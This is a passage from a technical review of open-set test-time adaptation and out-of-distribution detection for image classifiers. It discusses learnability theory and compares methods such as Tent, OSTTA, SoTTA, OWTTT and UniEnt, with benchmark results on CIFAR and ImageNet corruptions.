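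This condition fails when the known and unknown classes overlap. Suppose that 20% of foggy dogs look exactly like 20% of foggy foxes, and that all other images are easy to tell apart. A classifier evaluated only on dogs can avoid errors by accepting every image, and one evaluated only on foxes can do so by rejecting every image, so the right side of the equation is zero. A single classifier evaluated on both has to accept or reject the ambiguous images, and its lowest possible risk is $0.2\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$, or 10% when dogs and foxes are equally common.

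Which choice is better depends on $\alpha$, and a training set without foxes contains no information about $\alpha$. The learner must treat the ambiguous images the same way whether foxes make up 1% or 99% of the later stream. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable for any nontrivial family of classifiers if the theory allows every pair of known and unknown distributions. They proved a similar result for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$. There, the difficulty is that the best ranking may differ between unknown distributions.

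Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. A finite training set leaves gaps between the known examples, and an unknown class could occupy any of them. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable across all distributions without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that we should not expect any detection algorithm to work universally.

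The results are less discouraging for narrower problems. Fang and colleagues found that detection can be learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that some of the negative results come from requiring a uniform guarantee, meaning that one sample size is enough for every case. Several problems that are impossible under that requirement become learnable when the sample size can vary by case, and the paper gives algorithms for them.

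### Formal limits on adaptation

Separate theory covers domain adaptation to known classes. The learner in this setting has more information than fully test-time adaptation allows, but it may still be unable to find the right labels.

Suppose a single feature has the value −1 for dogs and 1 for cats in clear weather. In a new kind of fog, the stream contains two clusters, at 9 and 11. The cluster at 9 contains the dogs if the fog only adds 10 to the feature, but the cats if the fog reverses the feature's sign before adding 10. Assuming either change and undoing it would align the clusters perfectly with the training data and produce confident predictions, but the right assumption gives 100% accuracy and the wrong one gives 0%.

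Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) make the same general point in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. Their counterexample shows that features which look alike in both domains, together with low error on source data, do not guarantee low error on target data.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions would provide a guarantee. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) discusses three candidates:

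- **Covariate shift** as the only change between the domains.
- **A small divergence between the domains**, so that any two classifiers in the family disagree about as often on target inputs as on source inputs.
- **A good joint classifier**, meaning that some classifier in the family has a low error on both domains.

According to the survey, a small divergence and a good joint classifier are both necessary and together sufficient. Assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. With only covariate shift and a small divergence, the learner's error can exceed one half with high probability. An operator without target labels cannot check whether a good joint classifier exists, so a guarantee of this kind always depends partly on assuming that one does.

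Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that in some settings, unlabelled target examples provably reduce the number of labelled source examples a learner needs. But the total number of examples required can be very large, and it grows with the size of the input domain even under strong assumptions.

Neither theory fully describes open-set test-time adaptation. Fang and colleagues' learner has no access to the unlabelled stream, and domain adaptation theory usually assumes that every target input has a known class. A new cluster in the stream would be evidence of a new class if known images still looked as they did in training, or of a covariate shift if every class were known. Open-set test-time adaptation allows both kinds of shift, so the cluster could be evidence of either.

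### Full-spectrum detection

Full-spectrum detection tests whether a detector can tell if an image is unusual because its appearance has changed or because it shows an unknown class. A standard test compares ordinary images of known classes with images of unknown ones. The full-spectrum version adds corrupted or restyled images of known classes, such as foggy ones, which the detector should accept while still rejecting unknown classes.

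Yang and colleagues, who introduced the setting, found that it could reverse a detector's ranking. They trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used notMNIST, a set of letter images, as one of the unknown sets. The full-spectrum test added house numbers from SVHN and handwritten digits from USPS to the known images. The table gives AUROC on notMNIST.

| Detection score | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
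|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Energy | 99.7% | 25.5% |
| SEM | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The energy score fell from nearly perfect to far below chance. The original MNIST images made up only 22% of the known images in the larger test. If the score ranked those as well as before, the remaining digits scored as more "known" than the letters in only about 4% of pairs. An unfamiliar style of digit raised the detector's novelty score more than a change from digits to letters did.

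Another result suggests why the standard test did not reveal this. Yang and colleagues built a score from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect an image's style. On the standard test, its average AUROC was above 99% for every group of unknown images, so a detector could do well on that test by detecting covariate shift alone.

Their own score, SEM, tries to remove the contribution of style. It estimates how probable an image's high-level features $x$ are under the training data and subtracts the same quantity for the style features $x_n$:

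$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

Suppose a foggy dog has $\log p(x) = -12$ and $\log p(x_n) = -10$, because fog makes both its content features and its style unusual. A fox in clear weather has values of −9 and −1, because only its content is unusual. Ranking by $\log p(x)$ alone makes the fox seem more familiar than the dog. SEM subtracts the second value from the first, which gives the dog −2 and the fox −8 and correctly ranks the dog as more familiar.

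The subtraction assumes that content and style are independent, and it can worsen detection when style helps identify unknown images. On the standard digits test, SEM's average AUROC for unknown images that differ greatly from digits was 94.2%, compared with 99.8% for energy, because SEM discarded useful style information. The benefit was also smaller on natural images. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and corrupted versions included, SEM averaged 75.7% on similar unknown classes, compared with 71.6% for the largest softmax probability and 65.9% for energy.

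*OpenOOD v1.5* extended the full-spectrum test to ImageNet. Its images of known classes include 10,000 sampled from across ImageNet-C, as well as artistic renditions and the photographs of ImageNet-V2. All current approaches did considerably worse on this test than on the standard one. *ImageNet-OOD* found that detection scores tended to be lower for ImageNet-C images than for images of new classes, so the detectors tended to rate corrupted images as further from the training data.

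One weakness of the design is that it usually shifts only the known images. The test then contains clear and foggy images of dogs but only clear images of foxes, although a deployed camera would photograph both animals in the same weather. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this with ImageNet-FS-X, a benchmark that matches the style of unknown images to that of known ones so that researchers can measure the effects of the two shifts separately.

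A further objection is that a full-spectrum detector has to accept images that the model misclassifies. In the Tent experiments, a model trained on MNIST misclassified 71% of house numbers before adaptation, yet a full-spectrum detector for that model would have to accept every house number. *ImageNet-OOD* therefore distinguishes new-class detection, which accepts every shifted image of a known class, from failure detection, which accepts only those the classifier labels correctly. Failure detection may be more useful to an operator who wants to avoid wrong answers. It also links accuracy directly to rejection, because the detector should start to accept each image whose label adaptation corrects.

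### Do better classifiers detect better?

Accuracy and detection can vary independently under the formulas, but in trained networks they often improve together. The best evidence comes from Vaze and colleagues, who studied open-set recognition, in which a model classifies inputs from known classes and rejects inputs from new ones. They asked whether better ordinary classification would be enough to improve open-set recognition.

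Across three methods trained on small benchmarks that divide a dataset's classes into known and unknown, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Some of this could reflect differences between datasets, since handwritten digits are easier than photographs for both tasks. But accuracy and AUROC were also correlated among networks trained on ImageNet, at 0.88 for unknown classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00.

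Vaze and colleagues then deliberately improved the classifier. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the standard baseline had an AUROC of 57.7%. Longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing raised it to 82.7%, with the largest softmax probability still used as the score. The best specialised method had a reported AUROC of 79.3%. When they trained a leading specialised method the same way, its average advantage over the simple approach almost disappeared.

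One explanation for the link between accuracy and detection of unknown classes is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct. With unlimited data, minimising the usual training loss produces a calibrated classifier. A more accurate network should be better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better sign that its prediction may be wrong. The argument is weaker for unknown classes, because calibration describes predictions on known classes only. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on dogs, cats and horses and still assign every fox to "dog" with a probability of 0.99.

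Later results are mixed. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the correlation appeared to hold for image classifiers that also use text, but found no clear correlation for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. The detector that performed best on known classes was the worst at recognising unknown objects. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compared two ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network with 93.0% accuracy was worse at detecting unknown classes than the one with 91.0%. This is a single comparison, but it shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection.

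The choice of score also matters. *OpenOOD v1.5* trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes using seven methods, most of which alter the training images. The table gives AUROC on the harder unknown classes for four of these methods. The ASH detector modifies the network's internal activations before computing its score.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, largest softmax probability | AUROC, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
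| StyleAugment | 83.4% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| AugMix | 87.0% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| RegMixup | 87.3% | 84.1% | 79.4% |

Across all seven networks, accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC of the largest softmax probability, which matches the result of Vaze and colleagues. Its correlation with the AUROC of ASH is only 0.22. RegMixup produced the most accurate classifier and the best softmax detector, but the worst ASH detector. Seven networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the link between accuracy and detection seems to depend on the combination of training method and score, rather than hold for accurate classifiers in general.

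The correlation between accuracy and detection of unknown classes may also not hold under test-time adaptation. Vaze and colleagues compared fixed networks trained on labelled images, and chose unknown classes to emphasise new content and limit changes in appearance. Adaptation updates a single network without labels, using images whose appearance has changed, some of which may belong to unknown classes. A method that raises accuracy by making every prediction more confident could weaken the confidence signal on which the correlation depends.

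### When the two aims are compatible

Different objectives need not conflict. If dogs, cats, horses and foxes form four separate clusters even in fog, one model can identify the dogs, cats and horses and reject the foxes, with no error on either task. Tamang and colleagues write the joint goal as the sum of two solutions, one that minimises the risk from covariate shift and one that minimises the risk from semantic shift. But those solutions may be two different models, and a system with only one model needs it to keep both risks low.

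Fang and colleagues turn this requirement into a compatibility condition. For a given distribution of known inputs, a single classifier must come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible $R^{\text{in}}$ and, for every unknown distribution under consideration, to the lowest possible $R^{\text{out}}$. They proved that when there are finitely many known distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. A conflict can therefore arise because known and unknown inputs overlap or because the family of models is too limited to separate them, but having two objectives is not enough to cause one.

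Even when a suitable model exists, an adaptation step may not move towards it. The inner product of gradients, which helped explain when predicting rotations improves classification, also helps explain this. Suppose the classification loss on foggy dogs has the gradient (−2, −1) in two shared parameters. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 then changes the parameters by (0.2, 0.1). If the gradient of a fox's energy is (1, 1), the step raises that energy by about 0.3 and makes the fox easier to reject, but if the gradient is (−1, 1), the step lowers the energy by about 0.1 and makes the fox look more like a known class.

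Sekeh and Zhang (2026) build a theory on the sign of this inner product in *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer*. They assume that it is negative on average and call this a "gradient conflict" between accuracy and detection. But with their definition of energy, a negative inner product means that a step which reduces the classification loss also raises the energy of unknown inputs, as in the first case above. Their proof that both aims can improve together therefore assumes that the aims already agree. They reduce that assumption to an explicit condition only for a simplified one-layer transformer, so for ordinary networks the sign still has to be measured.

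## Unknown classes in the test stream and the first methods to handle them

In 2023 three groups began to test adaptation on streams that contained unknown classes. They mainly measured how much images from these classes harm accuracy on the known classes, so most of their experiments do not show whether the adapted model can reject such images. In 2024 Gao and colleagues measured accuracy and detection together for several methods, and found that some closed-set methods improve detection while others worsen it.

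### The first open-set streams

A driving model with no class for guardrails may label them as road, and entropy minimisation then increases its confidence in that wrong label. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and proposes a method, which later papers call OSTTA, that is designed to leave such mistakes out of the updates. *SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), whose method is called OWTTT, propose other methods for the same problem.

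The three groups did not build their streams in the same way:

| Method | Known classes | Unknown classes | Condition of the unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTTA | CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C | house numbers (SVHN) | same corruption as the known images |
| OSTTA | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-O | same corruption as the known images |
| SoTTA | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 objects or handwritten digits | clean |
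| OWTTT | CIFAR-10-C and others | house numbers and others | clean, according to Gao and colleagues |

Whether the unknown images are also corrupted matters because a filter might separate a clear fox from a foggy dog just by detecting the fog. This doesn't work if both animals are in fog, so Gao and colleagues consider the fully corrupted stream harder. They also consider it more realistic.

Gong and colleagues measured the harm to accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. They added as many unknown images as known ones, and in one test they used images of random pixels instead. The table gives accuracy on the known classes.

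| Method | Known classes only | With CIFAR-100 objects | With handwritten digits | With random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| New statistics alone | 78.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| Tent | 81.0% | 74.3% | 71.2% | 52.1% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 54.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 36.0% |
| SoTTA | 82.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 80.0% |

EATA was the most accurate method when every image belonged to a known class, but the least accurate adaptation method on each of the other streams, so its entropy filter gave little protection. The learning rate may partly explain this, because Gong and colleagues used 0.005 for EATA, while Gao and colleagues used 0.001 and saw a much smaller loss of accuracy.

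Gong and colleagues also tested images that an attacker had altered to cause errors on other images in the batch. The altered images lowered accuracy to 55.9% with new statistics and to 68.9% with Tent.

### Choosing which images to learn from

OSTTA compares the adapted model with the source model. Let $c$ be the class that the source model ranks first for an image $x$. OSTTA learns from the image only if

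$$p_{\text{adapted}}(c \mid x) \ge p_{\text{source}}(c \mid x).$$

Suppose the source model gives an image of a dog in fog a probability of 0.51 for "dog", and the adapted model gives it 0.70. OSTTA uses this image. It would skip an image of a fox in fog whose probability for "dog" drops from 0.60 under the source model to 0.45 under the adapted one.

Confidence in an image's most likely class can fall even though each entropy-minimisation step favours that class, because updates from other images change the same parameters. Lee and colleagues found that correctly classified images tend to produce similar gradients, which differ from those of images wrongly assigned to the same class. Updates from the correct images therefore reinforce one another and can outweigh the update from a misclassified image. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, the change in confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions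 with an AUROC of 89.4%, compared with 58.3% for the adapted model's confidence alone.

They then ran Tent with and without this filter through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, never resetting the model. One round covers all 15 corruptions. The table gives error rates on the known classes.

| Method | One round, known only | One round, with unknown | 50 rounds, known only | 50 rounds, with unknown |
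|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| New statistics alone | 14.5% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 15.7% |
| Tent | 12.6% | 27.8% | 45.8% | 85.2% |
| Tent with OSTTA | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 15.8% |

The filter prevented nearly all of the damage. But after 50 rounds with unknown classes, the filtered model was no more accurate than one that only replaced its normalisation statistics, so OSTTA's gradient steps no longer improved accuracy. The same was true on CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, where the two models differed by about 0.1 points. OSTTA's loss also includes the marginal-entropy term that SHOT uses to prevent collapse, so some of its advantage over plain Tent may come from that term.

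Lee and colleagues left the unknown images out of these error rates, but in a separate test they used the change in confidence as a detection score. They adapted a model with Tent for 50 rounds and measured how well each score separated correctly classified CIFAR-10-C images from corrupted images of house numbers. The AUROC was 83.5% for the change in confidence, 56.3% for the energy score and 50.8% for the largest softmax probability. The test inflates all three results because it leaves out known images that the model misclassified. It also puts the energy and softmax scores at a disadvantage, because they came from a model that long adaptation had probably damaged, whereas the change in confidence also uses the intact source model.

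SoTTA learns from a memory of 64 selected images instead of the current batch. The procedure has four steps:

1. SoTTA ignores an image for learning if its largest class probability is below a threshold, which is 0.99 for CIFAR-10-C.
2. If the image passes, it replaces a random image from the most common predicted class in the memory. This keeps the predicted classes balanced.
3. After every 64 test images, SoTTA computes normalisation statistics from the memory and averages them with the earlier ones, giving the new values a weight of 0.2.
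4. It then takes one entropy step on the memory, using the sharpness-aware update from SAR.

The statistics come from the memory, so a fox image that fails the confidence test affects neither the statistics nor the gradient. But a fox image that the model classifies as a dog with high confidence can still enter the memory.

SoTTA's confidence filter was harmful without the other parts of the method. Averaged over the ordinary stream and four contaminated ones, the source model was 57.7% accurate. Adding only the confidence filter to entropy minimisation gave 20.0%, and balancing the classes as well raised this to 57.9%. Because balancing helped so much, the filter probably failed on its own because the most confident predictions favoured a few classes. The sharpness-aware update alone reached 75.4%, and the complete method reached 81.9%. SoTTA's robustness therefore comes more from how it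 updates the model than from recognising unknown images.

The threshold also has to suit the dataset. Gong and colleagues lowered it to 0.66 for CIFAR-100-C and 0.33 for ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, adding clean CIFAR-100 images reduced SoTTA's accuracy from 39.8% to 27.9%, only slightly above SAR's 27.6%. SoTTA aims to protect accuracy and has no step for rejecting an image. In Li and Shelhamer's 2026 benchmark, it had a lower detection AUROC than the source model.

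STAMP also learns from a memory. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as storing images whose predictions have low entropy and a consistent label. A single batch may contain many unknown images, so a memory that admits only stable predictions is safer to learn from. Like SoTTA's memory, STAMP's relies on the model being less certain or less consistent about foxes than about dogs.

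### Prototypes and rejection in OWTTT

OWTTT combines adaptation with an explicit decision to reject. It represents each known class by a prototype, a vector that marks the centre of the class in the source model's feature space. For an image with features $f(x)$, its score is

$$o(x) = 1 - \max_k \cos\big(f(x), p_k\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the prototype of class $k$. The score is low when the image lies close to some known class in direction.

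Li and colleagues observed that the scores in a mixed stream form two groups, so they set the threshold from the scores. OWTTT tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that minimizes the sum of the two groups' variances. For scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.4 gives two groups with a variance of 0.0025 each. A threshold of 0.15 would group the last three scores, whose variance is about 0.047. OWTTT therefore picks a threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 and rejects the two images that score above it.

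OWTTT also trains on the rejected images, because if it skipped them, their features might still lie close to those of known classes. To separate them, it creates new prototypes from images that are far from every existing prototype. It trains the network to move accepted images towards their class prototypes and rejected images away from all class prototypes. It stores the new prototypes in a fixed-length queue, because the network keeps changing and old ones become out of date.

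OWTTT adds a second loss to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. This loss keeps the overall distribution of accepted features close to the source distribution, which the method summarises by a mean and a covariance matrix. Computing these statistics beforehand requires access to the training data, so someone who downloads a classifier without them may not be able to use OWTTT as designed.

Li and colleagues point out that unknown objects resembling the known classes are much harder to reject than random noise. Their example is a CIFAR-10 model that receives corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The scores of such images are less likely to form the clearly separate group that the threshold relies on.

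### How closed-set adaptation changes detection

Gao and colleagues compared several adaptation methods on the harder kind of stream, in which the known and unknown images have the same corruption. Each batch of 200 contained equal numbers of both. The stream went through the 15 corruptions at severity 5 without resets, and the energy score served as the detector. The source model was a Wide ResNet whose training had included strongly altered images. This table gives the results for CIFAR-10-C with corrupted house numbers as the unknown classes:

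| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% | 68.4% |
| New statistics alone | 84.2% | 80.4% | 76.8% | 72.1% |
| CoTTA | 85.8% | 85.9% | 72.4% | 77.3% |
| Tent | 79.4% | 65.4% | 95.9% | 56.7% |
| EATA | 80.9% | 84.3% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| OSTTA | 84.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 65.2% |

New statistics and CoTTA improved both accuracy and AUROC, and Tent lowered both. EATA was slightly less accurate than the source model, but its AUROC was 6.4 points higher. OSTTA was 2.7 points more accurate than the source model, with an AUROC 5.2 points lower. The comparison may understate how well OSTTA can perform, because it used the energy score instead of the change in confidence.

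On CIFAR-100-C, with the same unknown images, every method improved on the source model:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 53.3% | 60.6% | 95.0% | 39.9% |
| New statistics alone | 57.2% | 72.5% | 84.3% | 47.1% |
| CoTTA | 56.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 49.0% |
| Tent | 54.7% | 65.0% | 94.8% | 42.2% |
| EATA | 60.6% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 57.2% |
| OSTTA | 60.0% | 75.4% | 82.8% | 51.4% |

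Even here, Tent was worse on all four measures than using new statistics alone, so its gradient steps undid part of the benefit of the new statistics. EATA was the best method on every measure, although it had lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

These rankings also depend on the length of the stream. Gao and colleagues repeated the 15 corruptions ten times without resetting the models. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA led on both accuracy and AUROC after one round, but by the end its accuracy had fallen to 35.9% and its AUROC to 47.3%, slightly below chance. EATA's AUROC fell to 64.5%. OSTTA changed little, with an accuracy of 83.8% and an AUROC of 71.9%.

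### Contaminated statistics and forced confidence

One of Gao and colleagues' two explanations for the damage is that unknown images contaminate the normalisation statistics, which then no longer describe the known classes in the current conditions.

In the earlier example of a normalisation layer, a channel had a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 over foggy images of known animals. A photograph of a dog with a value of 5 standardised to 1, and the layer's output was 2. Suppose half of the batch now consists of foggy foxes, for which the channel has a mean of 8 and a variance of 1. The mean over the whole batch is then 6 and the variance is 5, so the same photograph of the dog standardises to about −0.45, and the layer's output is about −0.17.

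The other explanation is that entropy minimisation makes the model confident about images that have no correct class, which removes some of the uncertainty a detector could have used to tell a fox from a dog.

Lee and colleagues' error rates can be used to compare the two effects, because their source model was as accurate on CIFAR-10-C as Gao and colleagues' model. Adding unknown classes raised the error of new statistics alone by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.4 points on CIFAR-100-C. It raised Tent's error by 15.2 and 9.2 points over one round. Contaminated statistics therefore caused some of the added error, but most of Tent's added error came from its gradient steps, which the contaminated statistics may also have misdirected.

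Detection shows the same pattern. On CIFAR-10-C, the AUROC was 80.4% with new statistics and 65.4% with Tent, although both normalise with the mixed batches. New statistics also beat the source model, so correcting for the corruption helped more than the contamination hurt, at least with equal numbers of known and unknown images.

### UniEnt: lowering and raising entropy

Gao and colleagues' method, UniEnt, estimates which images are unknown and includes them in the update. It lowers prediction entropy on the images that seem known and raises it on the others.

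It starts with a score similar to OWTTT's:

$$S(x) = \nu\!\left(\max_c \cos\big(g_0(x), p_c\big)\right),$$

where $g_0(x)$ is the feature vector from the unchanged source model, $p_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, and $\nu$ rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Using the source model keeps the score from drifting as adaptation proceeds.

Prototypes normally require source data, for example to average the features of each class. Gao and colleagues instead use the weight vectors of the source model's final linear layer, one per class, as prototypes, and so describe UniEnt as source-free. UniEnt still needs a copy of the source model, and each class's weight vector must point roughly towards that class's features.

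UniEnt then fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the scores. The component with the higher mean represents the known classes, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that an image belongs to it. UniEnt treats an image as known if $\pi(x)$ is at least 0.5. For example, if the two components have means of 0.8 and 0.4, equal weights, and standard deviations of 0.1, an image with a score of 0.62 has a $\pi(x)$ of about 0.69 and is treated as known.

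The loss for a batch is

$$L = \bar{H}_{\text{known}} - \lambda_1 \bar{H}_{\text{unknown}} - \lambda_2 H(\bar{p}),$$

where the first two terms contain the average entropies of the two groups, and the last is the marginal-entropy term against collapse. Minimising the loss makes the predictions for the apparently known images more certain and the predictions for the apparently unknown ones more even. If a foggy fox gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a step of size 1 on its logits that raises entropy would reduce the leading probability to about 0.52, whereas Tent's step would increase it to 0.68.

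A hard division gives an image with a $\pi$ of 0.49 the opposite treatment from one with a $\pi$ of 0.51. The weighted version, UniEnt+, replaces the division with

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\pi_i - \lambda_1(1-\pi_i)\Big]H_i - \lambda_2 H(\bar{p}),$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $H_i$ the entropy of image $i$. This is Gao and colleagues' formula with the two entropy terms combined. The bracket is zero at $\pi_i = \lambda_1/(1+\lambda_1)$, so with $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, one of the values they tested, UniEnt+ raises entropy only for images with a $\pi$ below about 0.17. An image with a $\pi$ of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.28, and UniEnt+ gently lowers its entropy, while UniEnt would raise it. UniEnt+ thus reserves the push towards uncertainty for images that are probably unknown.

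### UniEnt's gains and costs

Both versions can be added to methods that minimise entropy. The table gives the results on the streams described above.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.4% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3% | 92.3% | 59.1% | 89.3% |
| Tent with UniEnt+ | 84.0% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 91.4% |
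| EATA | 80.9% | 84.3% | 60.6% | 88.6% |
| EATA with UniEnt | 84.3% | 97.2% | 59.8% | 93.4% |
| EATA with UniEnt+ | 85.2% | 97.0% | 59.7% | 94.2% |
| OSTTA | 84.4% | 72.7% | 60.0% | 75.4% |
| OSTTA with UniEnt | 82.5% | 96.2% | 58.7% | 94.8% |
| OSTTA with UniEnt+ | 84.3% | 97.4% | 58.9% | 95.4% |

AUROC rose in every case. For Tent on CIFAR-10-C, UniEnt also cut FPR95 from 95.9% to 36.7%. Accuracy rose for Tent on both datasets and for EATA on CIFAR-10-C, but it fell by up to 2.0 points for EATA on CIFAR-100-C and for OSTTA on both datasets.

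UniEnt still improves detection when the largest softmax probability replaces the energy score, raising Tent's OSCR on CIFAR-100-C from 36.9% to 55.4%. This check is useful because entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so raising entropy does not necessarily move the energy score in the right direction.

Removing the entropy-raising term shows that it causes the loss of accuracy. When UniEnt only lowered entropy on the apparently known images, Tent reached 85.0% accuracy and 81.8% AUROC on CIFAR-10-C. Also raising entropy on the other images increased AUROC to 92.3% but reduced accuracy to 84.3%. Across all three base methods and both datasets, adding this term reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points and increased AUROC by 3 to 14 points. Later critics of these opposing updates tried to avoid this loss of accuracy.

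Accuracy fell more for a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, with corrupted ImageNet-O images as the unknown classes. Adding UniEnt to EATA lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 59.4% and raised AUROC from 58.0% to 67.2%. OSCR, a combined measure, rose from 44.3% to 48.2%, so adding UniEnt was worthwhile by that measure, but a user who rarely meets unknown classes might prefer the original EATA.

Detection also remained poor on this dataset. With a ResNet-50, UniEnt raised Tent's AUROC only from 51.3% to 56.3%, and the best combination, EATA with UniEnt+, reached 59.5%. All combinations had an FPR95 above 93%. ImageNet-O contains new classes that look similar to those in ImageNet, whereas house numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. The high scores on the CIFAR streams therefore depend heavily on how easy the unknown images are to recognise.

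UniEnt did help over longer streams. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10-C, Tent had an accuracy of 32.6% and an AUROC of 60.9% on its own, and 84.1% and 88.5% with UniEnt. UniEnt worked less well with small batches, which give poor estimates of both the normalisation statistics and the two groups. With batches of eight images from CIFAR-100-C, Tent with UniEnt had an OSCR of 31.5%, compared with 39.9% for the source model.

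Gao and colleagues also varied the ratio of unknown to known images from 0.2 to 1. On CIFAR-100-C, UniEnt's OSCR stayed between 56% and 58%, while Tent's fell from 47.7% to 42.2%. The experiment did not cover streams with no unknown images or with only unknown images. A two-component mixture will usually split a batch into two groups even when every image belongs to a known class, and UniEnt would then raise entropy on some of those images. OWTTT's threshold has the same weakness.

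### Inputs of several modalities

AEO (2025) applies a related idea to inputs that combine several modalities, or types of data, such as video and sound. According to Hu and colleagues, it widens the gap in entropy between inputs from known and unknown classes so that the unknown classes are easier to identify when the data shift. A corruption may affect one modality more than another. For example, fog can obscure an animal in a video without changing the animal's sound.

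Hu and colleagues' own method for images, UAPA, still lowers entropy on one group of images and raises it on the other. But Hu and colleagues consider a single score too unreliable to separate the groups, so UAPA combines similarity to class prototypes with a separate estimate of uncertainty from the logits. It improved average OSCR over the strongest earlier method by 2.1 points on the CIFAR benchmarks and by 1.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

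## The trade-off between accuracy and detection, and attempts to remove it

UniEnt improved detection in all of Gao and colleagues' tests, but the term that raises entropy on apparently unknown images also lowered accuracy somewhat. In 2026 Li and Shelhamer measured this trade-off across several methods, and other groups proposed ways to remove it.

In any single model, a stricter threshold rejects more unknown images but also more known ones, unless the scores separate the two perfectly. Choosing an adaptation method can add a second trade-off if the methods that classify known images most accurately are poor at separating them from unknown ones, as measured by AUROC. A new method reduces this second trade-off only if it improves accuracy or AUROC without lowering the other.

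### Similar accuracy, different detection

Li and Shelhamer used CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, with equally corrupted house numbers as the unknown classes. Each batch of 200 images was half known and half unknown, and they reset the model before each corruption.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% | 68.4% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 82.7% | 63.7% |
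| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 88.8% | 63.7% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 61.3% | 77.4% |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5% | 87.4% | 60.7% | 77.5% |

The adapted models differed by less than two points in accuracy but by 19 points in AUROC. SoTTA was the most accurate and the worst at detection, with an AUROC almost ten points below the source model's. SAR improved on the source model in both accuracy and AUROC, so a gain in accuracy does not have to reduce detection. UniEnt's accuracy was 0.6 points lower than Tent's, but its AUROC was 17 points higher.

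The source model's figures match those of Gao and colleagues to within 0.01 points on all four measures, so the two groups probably used the same trained weights. However, Li and Shelhamer describe a 28-layer Wide ResNet, while Zhao and colleagues, who reran UniEnt with its official code, describe a 40-layer one. The other rows are not comparable, because Gao and colleagues never reset the model. Without resets, Tent had an accuracy of 79.4% and an AUROC of 65.4%, both lower than in the table, while UniEnt's AUROC was higher, at 92.3%. This is probably because a reset removes Tent's accumulated mistakes but also discards the separation that UniEnt has built up.

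### Thresholds and the methods' own filters

A system that rejects images needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. Li and Shelhamer searched for the entropy threshold with the highest average of two rates: the share of known images accepted and labelled correctly, and the share of unknown images rejected. They also measured both rates using each method's own filter to accept or reject images.

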